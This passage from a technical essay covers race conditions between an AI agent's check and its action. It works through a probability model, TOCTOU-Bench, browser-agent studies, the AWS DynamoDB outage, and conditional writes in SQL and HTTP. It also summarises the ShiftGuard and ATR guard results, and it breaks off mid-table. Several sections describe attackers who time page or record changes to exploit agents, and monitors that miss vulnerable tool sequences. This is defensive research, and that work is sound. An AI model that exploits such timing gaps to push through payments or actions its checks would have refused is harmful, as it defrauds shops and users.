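A simple model shows how much the length of the gap matters. Suppose that relevant changes, meaning those that would make the predicate false, arrive at random at an average rate r, and that each arrives independently of the others and of the guard's timing. Divide a gap of length a into n short slices. Each slice contains a change with probability of about ra/n, so the chance that all n slices are free of changes is (1 − ra/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−ra). The probability of at least one change during the gap is therefore

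$$p = 1 - e^{-ra}.$$

The table uses a rate of one relevant change an hour. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measured the two shorter gaps, which are the average times between an agent's tool calls with and without a step in which the model reasons about the result.

| Length of gap | Probability of a change | Expected cases in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds (two calls back to back) | 0.0019% | 19 |
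| 1.7 seconds (model reasons in between) | 0.047% | 472 |
| 1 hour (a person has to approve) | 63% | 632,000 |

For short gaps, the probability is almost exactly ra, so halving the gap halves the risk. The probability is 34% for the 25-minute wait in the refund example. Rereading the facts after the approval, a few seconds before the payment, removes nearly all of that risk.

The hard part is estimating the rate r. As with the stale reads at Facebook, an average over all records would be misleading, because the rate can be far higher when a guard is about to act. Changes also tend to cluster, although the model assumes they are independent. For example, if two agents start on the same refund within seconds of each other, one can act between the other's check and its action.

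Shraga and colleagues measured how often verdicts change in five simulated systems when nobody is interfering with them. They held each proposed action fixed and applied the same rule-based checker to the state at the time of the check and to later states. After eight simulation steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in a system that assigns computing jobs to servers and in 48.4% in the sensor network. A step stands for a different length of time in each system, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems by speed. Of the actions the checker had correctly approved, 3.4% to 24.7% were no longer acceptable eight steps later.

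The figures also show the limits of the formula. In the sensor network and one other system, the rate was already about 48% after one step and hardly rose after that. In a simulated online marketplace, it rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. If the formula held for verdicts, a rate of 16.5% per step would give 76% after eight steps. One reason for the difference is that a verdict can change and then change back. The formula gives the chance that something relevant happened during the gap. For a fact that can revert, such as an allowance that someone tops up, that chance is higher than the chance that the predicate is false at commit.

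### Attackers who choose the moment

The formula fails if an attacker times a change to fall between the check and the action. Even if the state changes only once a day on average, the attacker can make that change one second after the check. This requires only some sign that the check has taken place and enough time to make the change before the action.

Dean and Hu ran into this problem when they tried to make the Unix file check safe by piling up unlikely events. Their program repeated the check and the opening several times and verified that it had opened the same file each time. With k extra rounds, an attacker has to win 2k + 1 races in a row. If the chance of winning each race is p and the races are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability

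$$p^{\,2k+1}.$$

With seven extra rounds there are 15 races, and Dean and Hu estimated the chance of a successful attack at less than one in 10¹⁵. They also added random delays so that an attacker couldn't synchronize with the program.

A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues defeated this defence in 92 of 100 attempts on one operating system, 98 of 100 on another and all 100 on a third (*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, 2005). They detected when each check began and slowed the program down while they made their change, which made each race easy to win and winning 15 not much harder than winning one. The calculation was correct, but p, the chance of winning each race, was close to 1 rather than the assumed one in a thousand.

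Agents are exposed to the same kind of attack. A website's operator can see when an agent requests a page and knows that the agent will probably need several seconds to respond, which leaves time to change the page. Similarly, when a refund agent promises to look into a request, a dishonest customer can immediately ask a human employee for the same refund. Because attackers can time changes in this way, the number of changes in an ordinary week is a poor guide to the risk for a guard against fraud.

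### TOCTOU-Bench

Lilienthal and Hong built the first benchmark for these errors in tool-using agents, TOCTOU-Bench. They took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. They removed tasks about malicious instructions, which are a separate problem, and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, because a race needs both a check and a later action. For each of the 66 remaining tasks, they examined whether an early call in the reference solution reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. They labelled 56 tasks (85%) as vulnerable, meaning that a race is possible. The percentage therefore mostly reflects how often agents look something up and then act on it.

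Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences. The first rewrites the user's request before the agent receives it, for example to ask for a fresh check immediately before the action. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe plan vulnerable. They suggest that the effect was small because the tasks were so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools.

The second defence, state integrity monitoring, tries to detect dangerous sequences of calls. GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and labels every ordered pair of tools that could form a check followed by a dependent action. While the agent works, a monitor compares its calls with these pairs and halts the agent before it completes one. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions, but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Its score for separating vulnerable from safe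 sequences was 0.62 on the reference solutions and 0.57 on the agent's plans, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lilienthal and Hong say the monitor did poorly because it used only the tool descriptions, whereas they had also considered the request and the plan when they labelled the tasks by hand.

Tool fusing, the third defence, combines a dangerous pair of calls into a single tool that runs both in succession. In the Slack environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tool as atomic, meaning that it works as one indivisible step. This is true from the agent's point of view, but other programs can still change the data during the gap unless the underlying service prevents it. The fused tool must also perform the check itself, since the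 model no longer sees the first result before the action. That is easy for a condition such as "nobody has refunded this order" and much harder for a question that needs judgement, such as whether a photograph shows a defect.

With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the finding that 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable. One possible explanation is that it includes only vulnerabilities the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 plans is about eight, and eight of 66 runs is 12%. The fall from 12% to 8% is a difference of about three of the 66 runs, which is too few to show much.

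The experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models may write better plans or respond more to a rewritten request, and they may also spend longer reasoning. But the gap between the check and the action would remain as long as the two are separate tool calls.

### Browser agents and changing pages

In a March 2026 study, Jiang and colleagues staged three kinds of changes and observed how ten popular open-source agents handled them. They ran the agents on nine purpose-built web pages and five real sites, including eBay's homepage, which has rotating promotions, and a Google Sheet that several people were editing.

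| What changed after the agent looked | Example | Agents that failed | Failures in all agent-case pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription window covers the link the agent wanted | 7 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
| Data | A ticket goes from $500 to $700 after an agent with a $600 limit decides to buy | 10 of 10 | 70 of 70 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

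On the built pages, the changes followed a fixed schedule designed to catch agents while they were planning. The results therefore show what agents do when a page changes during planning, but not how often that happens. Not every failure would do damage. In two of the real-site cases, the agent only had to report a price, and the error was an outdated answer.

The three agents that resisted layout changes choose their target by its identity in the page's code. Most of the others click on a screen position, where there may be a different button by the time they click. The difference is the same as the one between a Unix file descriptor and a file name. The agent Midscene also reads the page's code, but it clicks on positions and failed like the others. When an agent targets an element by its identity and the element has disappeared, the action usually just fails. Targeting by identity doesn't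 help in the ticket example, because the "buy" button is still the right button and only the price has changed.

If a password expires before the agent uses it, the site rejects it and issues a new one. An agent that is always slower than the time limit can keep trying forever.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the vulnerable agents, a sample program from OpenAI. While the agent plans, a monitor records changes to the page's structure, text and element sizes. If it has recorded any change by the time the agent is about to act, the program cancels the action and alerts the user. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The error occurred in every case without the check, but never occurred with it. A warning in the agent's prompt made no difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

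About 0.13 seconds pass between the final check of the record and the action. With a planning time of around 10 seconds, this gap is about 77 times shorter than before. Some gap remains because browsers cannot freeze a page while a program checks it and acts, and because they report changes with a slight delay.

Jiang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows only that the agent will act 10 to 15 seconds after it loads the page, to test whether anyone could hit such a short gap. If every moment in that range is equally likely, the best possible chance of hitting a gap of 0.13 seconds is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. The attack worked twice in 1,000 trials with a change at a fixed time, and three times in 1,000 trials with a change at a random time. A single attempt is therefore unlikely to succeed, but at 0.2% per attempt, an attacker who can try 1,000 times has an 86% chance of succeeding at least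 once. A website that many agents visit gets that many attempts without extra effort.

The check also blocks some actions needlessly, because many pages constantly refresh their advertisements and the monitor can't always distinguish such changes from those that matter. It can miss important changes too, because it watches only the page, which is a copy of the authoritative state. If the seller's server has already raised the price but the page hasn't yet updated, the monitor records no change and the agent goes ahead. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers should let an agent submit an action together with a condition, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. Databases already offer this as conditional writes, which the next section covers.

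### A stale check at Amazon

In October 2025, a check that had gone stale caused a major failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in a system that involved no AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the failure. DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. Customers' programs find it through DNS, the directory that translates internet names into numerical addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up a new plan for distributing traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put these plans into effect, so the work can continue if one copy fails.

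Before an Enactor started to apply a plan, it checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in place. It then worked through a list of addresses and updated them one by one. This normally took little time, so the check was still valid when the Enactor reached the end of the list. On October 19 events took a different course:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found it to be newer and started work, but met unusually long delays and had to retry several updates.
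2. The Planner went on producing plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest to every address.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and with it every numerical address for the service.

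From 11:48 pm Pacific time, programs that tried to connect to DynamoDB in the region could not find it. The system was also in an inconsistent state that kept the Enactors from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand. DynamoDB recovered by 2:40 am, but services that depend on it had problems until that afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race.

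The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran, as was the guard's reading of the allowance at 10:25:03. According to a machine-made transcript of a later AWS talk, published by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an Enactor could update an address only while it held a lock on it, and each update verified that the lock was still in place. This prevented simultaneous writes, but it did not prevent an Enactor from writing an old plan. Waiting for locks also caused the delays that made the earlier check stale.

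After the outage, AWS engineers built a formal model of the system, a mathematical description that a computer can search for errors. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) reports that they found no such race in the first version and that later, gradual changes had introduced it. A review of the original design would therefore have missed the problem. Similarly, the gap between a refund guard's check and the refund can be harmless while one agent issues all the refunds, then become dangerous when the shop adds a second agent, even if nobody changes the guard's code.

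### Why a shorter gap is still a gap

Shortening the gap is worthwhile and often takes little work. In the simple model, cutting it from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds reduces errors from 472 to about 19 in a million actions. However, the model uses the same length for every gap. The Enactor's gap was nearly always short, and a rare long one led to the outage. A guard can't ensure that its own gap will stay short, because the computer may pause it after it has read the allowance, or the payment request may wait in a queue for a minute.

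More checks don't solve the problem either. Dean and Hu proved this for Unix, assuming that no call can both check a file and acquire it in one step, and that the attacker can win every race. Whatever sequence of calls the program makes, and however many checks it includes, the attacker puts the permitted file in place just before each check and the forbidden one just after it. Every check then approves the permitted file and every other call reaches the same forbidden file, so the program never gets inconsistent results. Dean and Hu note that the argument also applies outside the file system, wherever a program can't check something and acquire it in a single step.

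In the refund example, a guard that reads the payment records three times before allowing the call can still miss a refund issued after the third reading. The gap closes only if the payment processor checks for an earlier refund and records the new one in a single atomic step. If a colleague refunds the same order before that step, the agent's refund fails the check. If the colleague's refund comes after it, that refund fails instead, provided it has to pass the same check.

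## Checks made inside the write itself

The simplest operation that checks and changes a value in one step is compare-and-swap, an instruction that most modern processors have. A program gives it a memory location x, the value e that it expects to find there, and a new value n:

$$\mathrm{CAS}(x,e,n)=\begin{cases}\text{store } n \text{ in } x \text{ and report success} & \text{if } x=e\\ \text{change nothing and report failure} & \text{if } x\neq e\end{cases}$$

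No other program can change x between the comparison and the write. Suppose x is an allowance, and a guard has read it as 100 GBP. To pay out 80 GBP, the guard sends a request to set x to 20 only if it is still 100. If another agent has spent 50 GBP since the reading, x is 50, so the comparison fails and nothing changes. The guard can then read the new figure and decide again.

Comparing values misses a change that somebody has since reversed. If the allowance falls from 100 GBP to 50 and someone tops it up to 100 again, the comparison succeeds. That is harmless for an allowance, because the money is there, but it matters for rules about past events. A version token solves this problem if it changes with every write and never returns to an earlier value.

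### Optimistic control and locks

Databases apply the same idea to whole transactions. In *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981), Kung and Robinson proposed running transactions without locks, "hoping" that they would not conflict, and undoing a transaction when they did. UNSW's course notes, *Optimistic Concurrency Control (cont)*, divide the method into three phases. The transaction first reads from the database and makes its changes in a private copy. The database then checks for conflicts with other transactions and, if it finds none, writes the changes to the shared data. The check and the write have to work as one step, or another transaction could run between them.

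The alternative is to lock a record before reading it. Anyone else who wants to change the record must then wait until the transaction ends. *Concurrency Control in Database Systems* (2018), a summary of a 1981 proposal to combine the two methods, compares their drawbacks. Locking adds overhead, which matters most for small transactions. Optimistic transactions avoid that overhead, but longer ones are more likely to fail because more of the other transactions finish while they run.

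Both methods work badly if a transaction includes the agent's planning. If the refund agent locked the order and the allowance from 10:00 until the payment at 10:25, no other agent could spend from the allowance in that time. Under optimistic control, the others could carry on, but any of them could make the refund fail by spending a few pounds from the allowance. A guard can avoid both problems by leaving planning and approval outside the transaction, so that it contains only the final check and the write, which take milliseconds.

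### A version check and a predicate check

Suppose for now that the shop keeps its orders and its refund allowance in one database. The guard has read an allowance of 100 GBP at version 7. A conditional write with a version check looks like this:

```sql
UPDATE allowance
SET remaining = remaining - 80, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'refunds' AND version = 7;
```

A predicate check tests the fact that matters instead of the version:

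```sql
UPDATE allowance
SET remaining = remaining - 80, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'refunds' AND remaining >= 80;
```

In both cases the database returns the number of rows it changed. A count of one means the write went through, and zero means the condition failed. The two checks give different results when the record has changed but the refund still fits.

| What happened after the guard's read | State at the write | Version check | Predicate check |
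|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 GBP, version 7 | Allows | Allows |
| Someone corrected a note in the record | 100 GBP, version 8 | Blocks | Allows |
| Another agent spent 10 GBP | 90 GBP, version 8 | Blocks | Allows |
| Another agent spent 50 GBP | 50 GBP, version 8 | Blocks | Blocks |

The predicate check also works when two agents each try to pay 80 GBP at the same moment. The database locks the row during the first update, which leaves 20 GBP, and the second update waits for that lock. PostgreSQL then tests the condition again on the new row and changes nothing, because 20 is less than 80.

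The order needs its own condition, and the two updates have to succeed or fail together:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = true
WHERE id = 12345 AND delivered AND defective AND NOT refunded;

UPDATE allowance
SET remaining = remaining - 80, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'refunds' AND remaining >= 80;
-- COMMIT if each update changed one row, otherwise ROLLBACK
```

When a predicate is too complicated for a `WHERE` clause, the guard can read and lock the row with `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`, evaluate the predicate in ordinary code, and write before releasing the lock.

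### Conditions sent over the web

Most agent tools call web services and have no direct access to the database. HTTP, the protocol these services use, has its own version check. A server can attach an entity tag, or ETag, to each record it returns. The client sends the tag back in an `If-Match` header when it wants to change the record, and the server makes the change only if the tag is still current. Otherwise it returns error 412. According to the HTTP text that Fielding edited, such conditions are meant to prevent "lost updates", in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work.

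A client cannot assume that the server has checked the condition. The standard requires servers to evaluate `If-Match`, but Thomson (2025) explained on the HTTP working group's mailing list that this applies only to servers that choose to support it, and that most don't. A server without support may ignore the header and make the change. A guard's developer therefore has to test each service, for example by sending an outdated tag and confirming that the write fails. Servers can also require the header. GIG Cymru's *concurrency control*, a standard from the Welsh health service, requires them to answer a write without an `If-Match` header with error 428.

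*HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, July 2026) proposes stricter rules for services that people and automated clients share. It is one person's draft, not a standard, but it describes several ways a version check can fail even on a server that supports it. One is that background workers, scheduled jobs and administrators' tools often bypass the check by writing straight to the database, so the tag has to change with their writes too. The tag must also cover every value whose change could make the write unsafe. If the refund allowance is in a separate record, other agents can spend it without changing the order's tag.

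Another failure arises when a server accepts a request and carries it out later, because a check made on acceptance does not protect the later commit. If the payment processor checks the tag at 10:25, queues the refund and pays it at 10:40, the check-use gap is 15 minutes, even though the client used `If-Match` correctly. Jurkovikj allows three remedies: the server can commit the change to the shared record before answering, reserve the matched version until the commit, or check again at the commit.

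Kubernetes offers both kinds of check. Every object has a resource version, and a client that replaces an object sends back the version it read. If the object has changed since then, the server returns a conflict error. The documentation warns that this can make updates difficult when other programs keep changing the object, even in fields the client isn't editing. A client can instead send a patch with a test condition, such as "increase this counter if it is now 4". If the condition holds, the patch succeeds even if the rest of the object has changed. A single request can change only one object, so neither method can make changes to two objects succeed or fail together. The SQL transaction can do this for the order and the allowance.

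### ShiftGuard's paired changes

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (September 2026), Zheng and colleagues measured how much the choice of condition matters in their system, ShiftGuard. They later added tests on a real PostgreSQL database. The tests cover sixteen operations in job scheduling, data pipelines, storage and access rights, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting an approved role.

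For each operation, they wrote harmful changes that make the predicate false and harmless ones that look similar but leave it true. One operation promotes a data snapshot, making it the official version. The agent has seen that the snapshot passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, and that policy allows the promotion. The record is at version 1.

| Change before the commit | Record's version | Promotion still safe? | Global guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
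|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now fails | 2 | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit counter goes up | 2 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Only information outside the versioned record changes | 1 | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The global guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed since the agent's read. The version guard checks only the record the agent read, and the predicate guard evaluates the conditions again. All three run in the same atomic step as the write.

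Zheng and colleagues recorded each model's proposals once and replayed them through every guard, so differences between guards cannot come from variation in the proposals. A program with fixed rules scored the results. Each model received 1,152 decisions: 480 with a harmful change, 480 with a harmless change and 192 with no change. Of the harmless changes, 384 raised the record's version and the other 96 did not.

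### What each guard allowed and blocked

These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3-4B. The figures for unsafe writes and safe completions are shares of all 1,152 decisions.

| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without a check | 41.7% | 0% | 58.3% |
| Check, then write separately | 41.7% | 0% | 58.3% |
| Global guard | 0% | 100% | 34.9% |
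| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 43.2% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 76.6% |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 76.6% |
| Row lock, then check and write | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |

The separate check could not catch any of the changes because the tests made each one after the check and before the write. Every method that combined the check with the write prevented all unsafe writes, so these methods differ only in how much safe work they allowed. The version guard blocked 80% of safe writes because 384 of the 480 harmless changes raised the version. That share depends on the mix of tests and would have been lower with fewer edits to unrelated fields.

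The predicate guard scored 76.6%, even though only 58.3% of the decisions involved no harmful change. A blocked action seems to count as a success if its intended result was already in place, for example because an earlier attempt had worked. The row lock scored even higher. It made the competing program wait, so many changes that would have been harmful happened only after the agent had finished.

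The 41.7% figure doesn't measure how often agents make unsafe writes in practice, because the researchers chose the number of harmful changes. They also scripted the operations and wrote the conditions themselves, so the predicate guard's perfect score depends on those conditions fitting the tests. The failures described below show what happens when they don't. The models were small open ones, mostly with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion, would have made unsafe writes in 38.5% and 41.7% of cases without a guard. Size made little difference because none of the models had access to the change that made the action unsafe.

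### Version numbers copied by the model

The version guard in the table used a version number that the runtime, the program around the model, recorded when the model read the data. Zheng and colleagues also tested a second guard that relied on the model to repeat the number in its proposal. Across the three models in the original recordings, the second guard let through an average of 4.9% unsafe writes, and the first let through none.

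A model that miscopies the version number can defeat the check. Suppose it reads version 1, somebody then makes a harmful change that raises the version to 2, and the model writes "2" in its proposal. The numbers match, so the guard does not detect the change. If the model makes the same mistake when nothing has changed, the guard refuses a safe action.

All of the 4.9% came from Phi-4-mini, which had an unsafe-write rate of 14.7%, while the other two models had none. In a new round of recordings, the rate was 31.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.1% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.1% for the largest Gemma model. Better models evidently copy numbers more reliably, but the runtime can keep the number itself. The Kubernetes documentation likewise requires clients to return resource versions unmodified.

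### Forced and random timing

In another PostgreSQL test, Zheng and colleagues made each change happen between the check and the write. They tested each method in 3,520 attempts, 1,600 of which included a harmful change. Checking and writing in separate steps produced an unsafe write in all 1,600, or 45.5% of all attempts.

In the next experiment, the timing varied. Up to sixteen background programs each changed records about twenty times a second, while four agents waited 0.05 or 0.3 seconds between reading and acting. The separate check allowed unsafe writes in at most one in 400 attempts, compared with up to 66% of attempts when there was no check.

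The length of the gap explains most of the difference. Without a check, the gap includes the agent's whole waiting time, but a check just before the write cuts it to a fraction of a millisecond. At the busiest settings, the record changed during about 78% of the 0.3-second waits. By the formula from the previous section, that is about five changes a second, which gives a 0.2% chance that the record changes during a 0.4-millisecond gap.

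An ordinary load test could therefore easily miss the flaw. A check-then-write guard may show no errors in a few hundred tries, even though an attacker who controls the timing could succeed every time. The forced test exposes the flaw at once. The random test also favors the separate check because the database was on the same machine, which kept the gap between check and write short. The gap is much longer for a guard that contacts a payment processor over the internet.

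The random test showed that the global guard is impractical. In one run with a single background program, the agent's own record changed during only 0.2% of the gaps, but the guard blocked 92.5% of attempts because something had changed elsewhere. The version guard did well when few programs were active. At one of the busiest settings, where 70% of changes were harmless, it needlessly blocked 45.5% of attempts and completed only 33.5% safely, while the predicate guard completed 77.8% safely. All the methods, including row locks and serializable transactions, usually took less than a millisecond, so speed is little reason to choose a weaker check when a model takes seconds to plan.

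### Conditions missing from the predicate

A predicate guard protects only against the dangers its author thought of. Zheng and colleagues removed or damaged one part of the predicate at a time and counted the harmful changes that got through in the forced test.

| Defect in the predicate | Harmful changes let through |
|---|---|
| No policy condition | 100% of the policy changes |
| No condition on the record's status | 81% of the cases with a stale status |
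| No test of whether the action has already happened | 25% of the cases where an earlier write was delayed or had an unclear outcome |
| No integrity condition | None |
| Policy read from an outdated copy | 100% of the policy changes |
| Conditions tested on a neighbouring record | 100% of the policy changes and 81% of the cases with a stale status |

Leaving out the integrity condition did no harm because the test for an earlier completion covered the same cases. When both were missing, 25% of the partly completed actions also got through. An outdated policy was as bad as no policy, even though the check was part of the write. Atomicity prevents changes between the guard's test and its write, but it can't correct a value that was already wrong.

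These defects are hard to notice because none of them caused a needless block. An overly strict condition annoys someone soon after it goes into use, but nobody complains about a refund that goes through smoothly.

Zheng and colleagues also wrote down five hazards that their original predicates did not cover, before they repaired the predicates:

- promoting a snapshot after someone has promoted a newer one from the same dataset,
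- granting a role after the approval has expired,
- deleting a file after a job has started to refer to it,
- adding workers to a job after the shared quota has run out,
- changing a credential while another change to it is in progress.

The original predicate stays true in each case, so a guard that tests only that predicate allows the action. For the snapshot, the role and the credential, a field changes in the record the agent read, so one more condition is enough. A version check should also catch such a change even if nobody foresaw it, which is an advantage of checking more than strictly necessary. In the other two cases, the new fact is in a different table, and neither the record's version nor its other fields change.

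### Deleting a file that a job has started to use

The deletion case shows why adding the missing condition can fail. The shop's database has a table of files, which Zheng and colleagues call artifacts, and a table of references from jobs to those files. A program may mark artifact 7 as deleted only if no job refers to it. The obvious repair is to look for references in a subquery, a query inside the condition:

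```sql
UPDATE artifacts
SET deleted = true
WHERE id = 7 AND NOT deleted
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM refs WHERE artifact_id = 7);
```

The check and the write are now in one statement, but the following can still happen.

| Step | Job that needs the file | Program that deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds that artifact 7 exists and adds a reference, without committing yet | |
| 2 | | Looks for references, finds none and marks the artifact deleted |
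| 3 | Commits the reference | |
| 4 | | Commits the deletion |

The subquery cannot return the reference in step 2 because the job hasn't committed it. Neither program has to wait for the other, since one adds a row to the references table and the other changes a row in the artifacts table. The job is left with a reference to a deleted file. This is an example of write skew, which couldn't affect the allowance because both refunds had to change the same row.

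In the ShiftGuard tests, a lock shared by the two programs solved the problem where the subquery had not. Both begin by locking the artifact's row, even though the job doesn't intend to change it:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT deleted FROM artifacts WHERE id = 7 FOR UPDATE;
-- deletion: look for references; if there are none, mark as deleted
-- job: if the artifact is not deleted, add the reference
COMMIT;
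```

If the deletion gets the lock first, the job waits, then finds the artifact deleted and adds no reference. If the job gets the lock first, the deletion waits, then finds the new reference and stops. The deletion has to search for references in a separate query that starts after it gets the lock, because in PostgreSQL's default mode a query that began earlier could still use its old view of the references table.

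The lock works only if every program that adds references takes it, so one import script that doesn't will bring the error back. Serializable transactions remove the need to choose the right row to lock, because the database detects the dangerous pattern and cancels one of the transactions. However, both programs must use them, and the cancelled program has to try again. A third solution is to keep a count of references in the artifact's own row and make every job update it. Both programs then have to change the same row, so a simple condition such as `reference_count = 0` is enough.

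If the agent's authority is in a separate table, a manager could revoke it after a subquery has read it but before the refund commits. A shared lock on the authority record (`FOR SHARE` in PostgreSQL) makes the revocation wait while letting other refunds read the record.

A database lock does not help if the authority is in another system. Zheng and colleagues tested this arrangement with a guard that checked the policy outside the transaction and everything else inside it. With forced timing, it let through every harmful policy change, as did the guard with no policy condition. These were 8.3% of all replayed decisions for most of the models. With random timing, unsafe writes reached at most 0.5%. To close this gap, the two systems must cooperate, which a later section covers.

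### Confidence and refusals

The first version of the study also tested whether a model's own confidence could replace such checks. Each model stated how confident it was in its proposal. Correct proposals had higher confidence than incorrect ones in 57% of comparisons for Gemma, 52% for Qwen and 41% for Phi, where guessing would give 50%. Weak results are to be expected, because a stale record looks the same to the model as a fresh one.

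A gate that used agreement between repeated answers didn't help either. It left 30.7% unsafe writes, compared with 30.2% for a gate that picked cases at random with the same checking budget. A warning in the prompt about outdated data changed nothing for Qwen and Gemma. It made Phi decline to act more often, which reduced its unsafe writes from 34.6% to 30.1% but also reduced its safe completions.

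The text the model read after a block had a much larger effect. Zheng and colleagues took 1,839 proposals that had become unsafe, told the model that the guard had refused them, and counted how often it proposed the same action again.

| Refusal notice | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The record has changed, with a new reading from a copy | 48.2% |
| The record has changed, with a new reading of the authoritative state | about 27% |
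| The action's conditions no longer hold | about 5% |
| The same, naming the condition that failed | 1.6% |

The worst cases were those in which the action had already succeeded but the copy didn't show it yet. In the refund example, an agent would read "no refund" from a lagging copy and propose a second payment. In these cases, the models tried again 82% of the time when told only that the record had changed, and 1.9% of the time when the notice named the failed condition.

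The benefit of a more specific notice varied widely between models. For Llama-3.2-3B, the most specific notice reduced unsafe retries by 92 percentage points compared with the least specific one. Phi and Qwen did just as well with the general notice about conditions as with the one that named the condition. Larger models may need less help, but the test did not include any.

A predicate guard would block an unsafe retry again, though some time would be lost, but a version guard might let it through. Once the agent rereads the record, the runtime holds the new version number, so the retry passes the version check even if the predicate is false. For the same reason, Jurkovikj forbids clients from retrying by just replacing the old tag with the current one. They must first compare the new state with what they intended to do. A guard that relies on version numbers must evaluate the predicate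 again at that point.

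## Tracking the facts a pending action depends on

The predicate guards above could test the right facts because a developer had written each operation's conditions into the database statement. An agent's refund can depend on readings from several systems and then wait 25 minutes for a manager. To recheck the refund, a guard needs a record that links it to those readings. Two systems from 2026 build this record differently. ATR stores the conditions behind each pending action, while MasuGate has the owners of shared data declare which facts each policy reads and each action changes.

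### The record behind a pending refund

Lyu and colleagues designed ATR for agents that act long after they have read the facts. It keeps a graph with four kinds of entries:

- A read is a value the agent fetched, such as the allowance of 100 GBP, along with its version token.
- A decision is a conclusion from those reads, here that the order qualifies for a refund, along with the conditions that must stay true.
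- An intent is the proposed operation, "issue an 80 GBP refund".
- An effect is the operation that pays out the money.

ATR links reads to decisions, decisions to intents, and intents to effects. A decision can depend on many reads, and one read can support several decisions. Each condition specifies the data it needs and the code that tests it. The model's written reasoning may help an auditor later, but ATR never accepts it as grounds for an action.

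When a record changes, ATR looks up which decisions used it, follows the links to the pending actions and tests only the conditions along those links. For example, if the allowance changes, ATR tests whether 80 GBP still fits within it but doesn't retest the delivery condition. Notices of such changes can arrive late or get lost, so ATR treats them only as early warnings. Just before an action takes effect, ATR rereads all the required facts and compares their version tokens with the stored ones.

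### Keep, refresh, replan or block

ATR has four possible responses to a change. Lyu and colleagues illustrate them with changes that occur after the agent has proposed the refund.

| Change | Condition affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The allowance falls from 100 to 90 GBP | 80 ≤ 90 is still true | Keep: the refund stays as proposed |
| The customer's display name changes | None | Refresh: ATR updates the name and keeps the refund |
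| Someone corrects the defect flag to "no" | "Defective" is now false | Replan: the agent has to reconsider the task |
| The allowance falls from 100 to 50 GBP | 80 ≤ 50 is false | Block: the refund must not go out |
| Another worker issues the refund | "Not refunded" is now false | Block |

All five changes raise a version number, so a version guard would stop the refund in every case. If several conditions give different outcomes, ATR applies the most severe one. It also blocks the action if it cannot evaluate a critical condition because a value is missing or contradictory.

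The developer decides in advance whether a failed condition leads to replanning or blocking. Replanning makes sense when the task may still have a solution. For example, an agent that learns the product isn't defective might offer a return instead of a refund.

### Five assumptions behind the guarantee

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that an effect cannot commit through ATR while a critical condition is false. The proof requires five assumptions:

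1. **Complete dependencies.** Every fact that can affect the refund has a recorded path to it. If the account's fraud flag has no such path, ATR ignores a change to the flag.
2. **Sound checks.** The code for each condition gives the right answer. A check that confuses pounds with pence would break this assumption.
3. **Faithful tokens.** Any change that could alter a condition also changes the version token. A script that edits the allowance without raising its version would get past ATR.
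4. **Matching readings.** The token that ATR sends to the target system belongs to the same reading that it checked. If ATR checked the allowance at version 7 but sent version 8, the target could accept a value that nobody had tested.
5. **Atomic enforcement.** The target system commits the refund only if all the required tokens are still current at that moment.

The guarantee covers only facts whose tokens the target can check. In one test, Lyu and colleagues approved a refund, changed an external policy limit to disallow it, and then tried to commit the refund. All 100 attempts succeeded when the target checked only the order's version, and all 100 failed when it also checked the policy's token. Every attempt repeated the same sequence of events, so the test demonstrates the flaw and the remedy but not how often the problem occurs. If the target cannot check a fact's token, ATR marks the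 fact as unbound and by default blocks irreversible effects.

### What 210,000 runs of 15 cases show

The main test covered refunds, repairs to cloud systems and purchasing, with five possible changes in each. Lyu and colleagues ran these 15 cases 210,000 times in shuffled order and compared ATR with three simpler methods.

| Method | Harmful changes let through | Harmless changes that forced a new plan | Median checking time |
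|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% | – |
| New plan after any version change | 0% | 100% | – |
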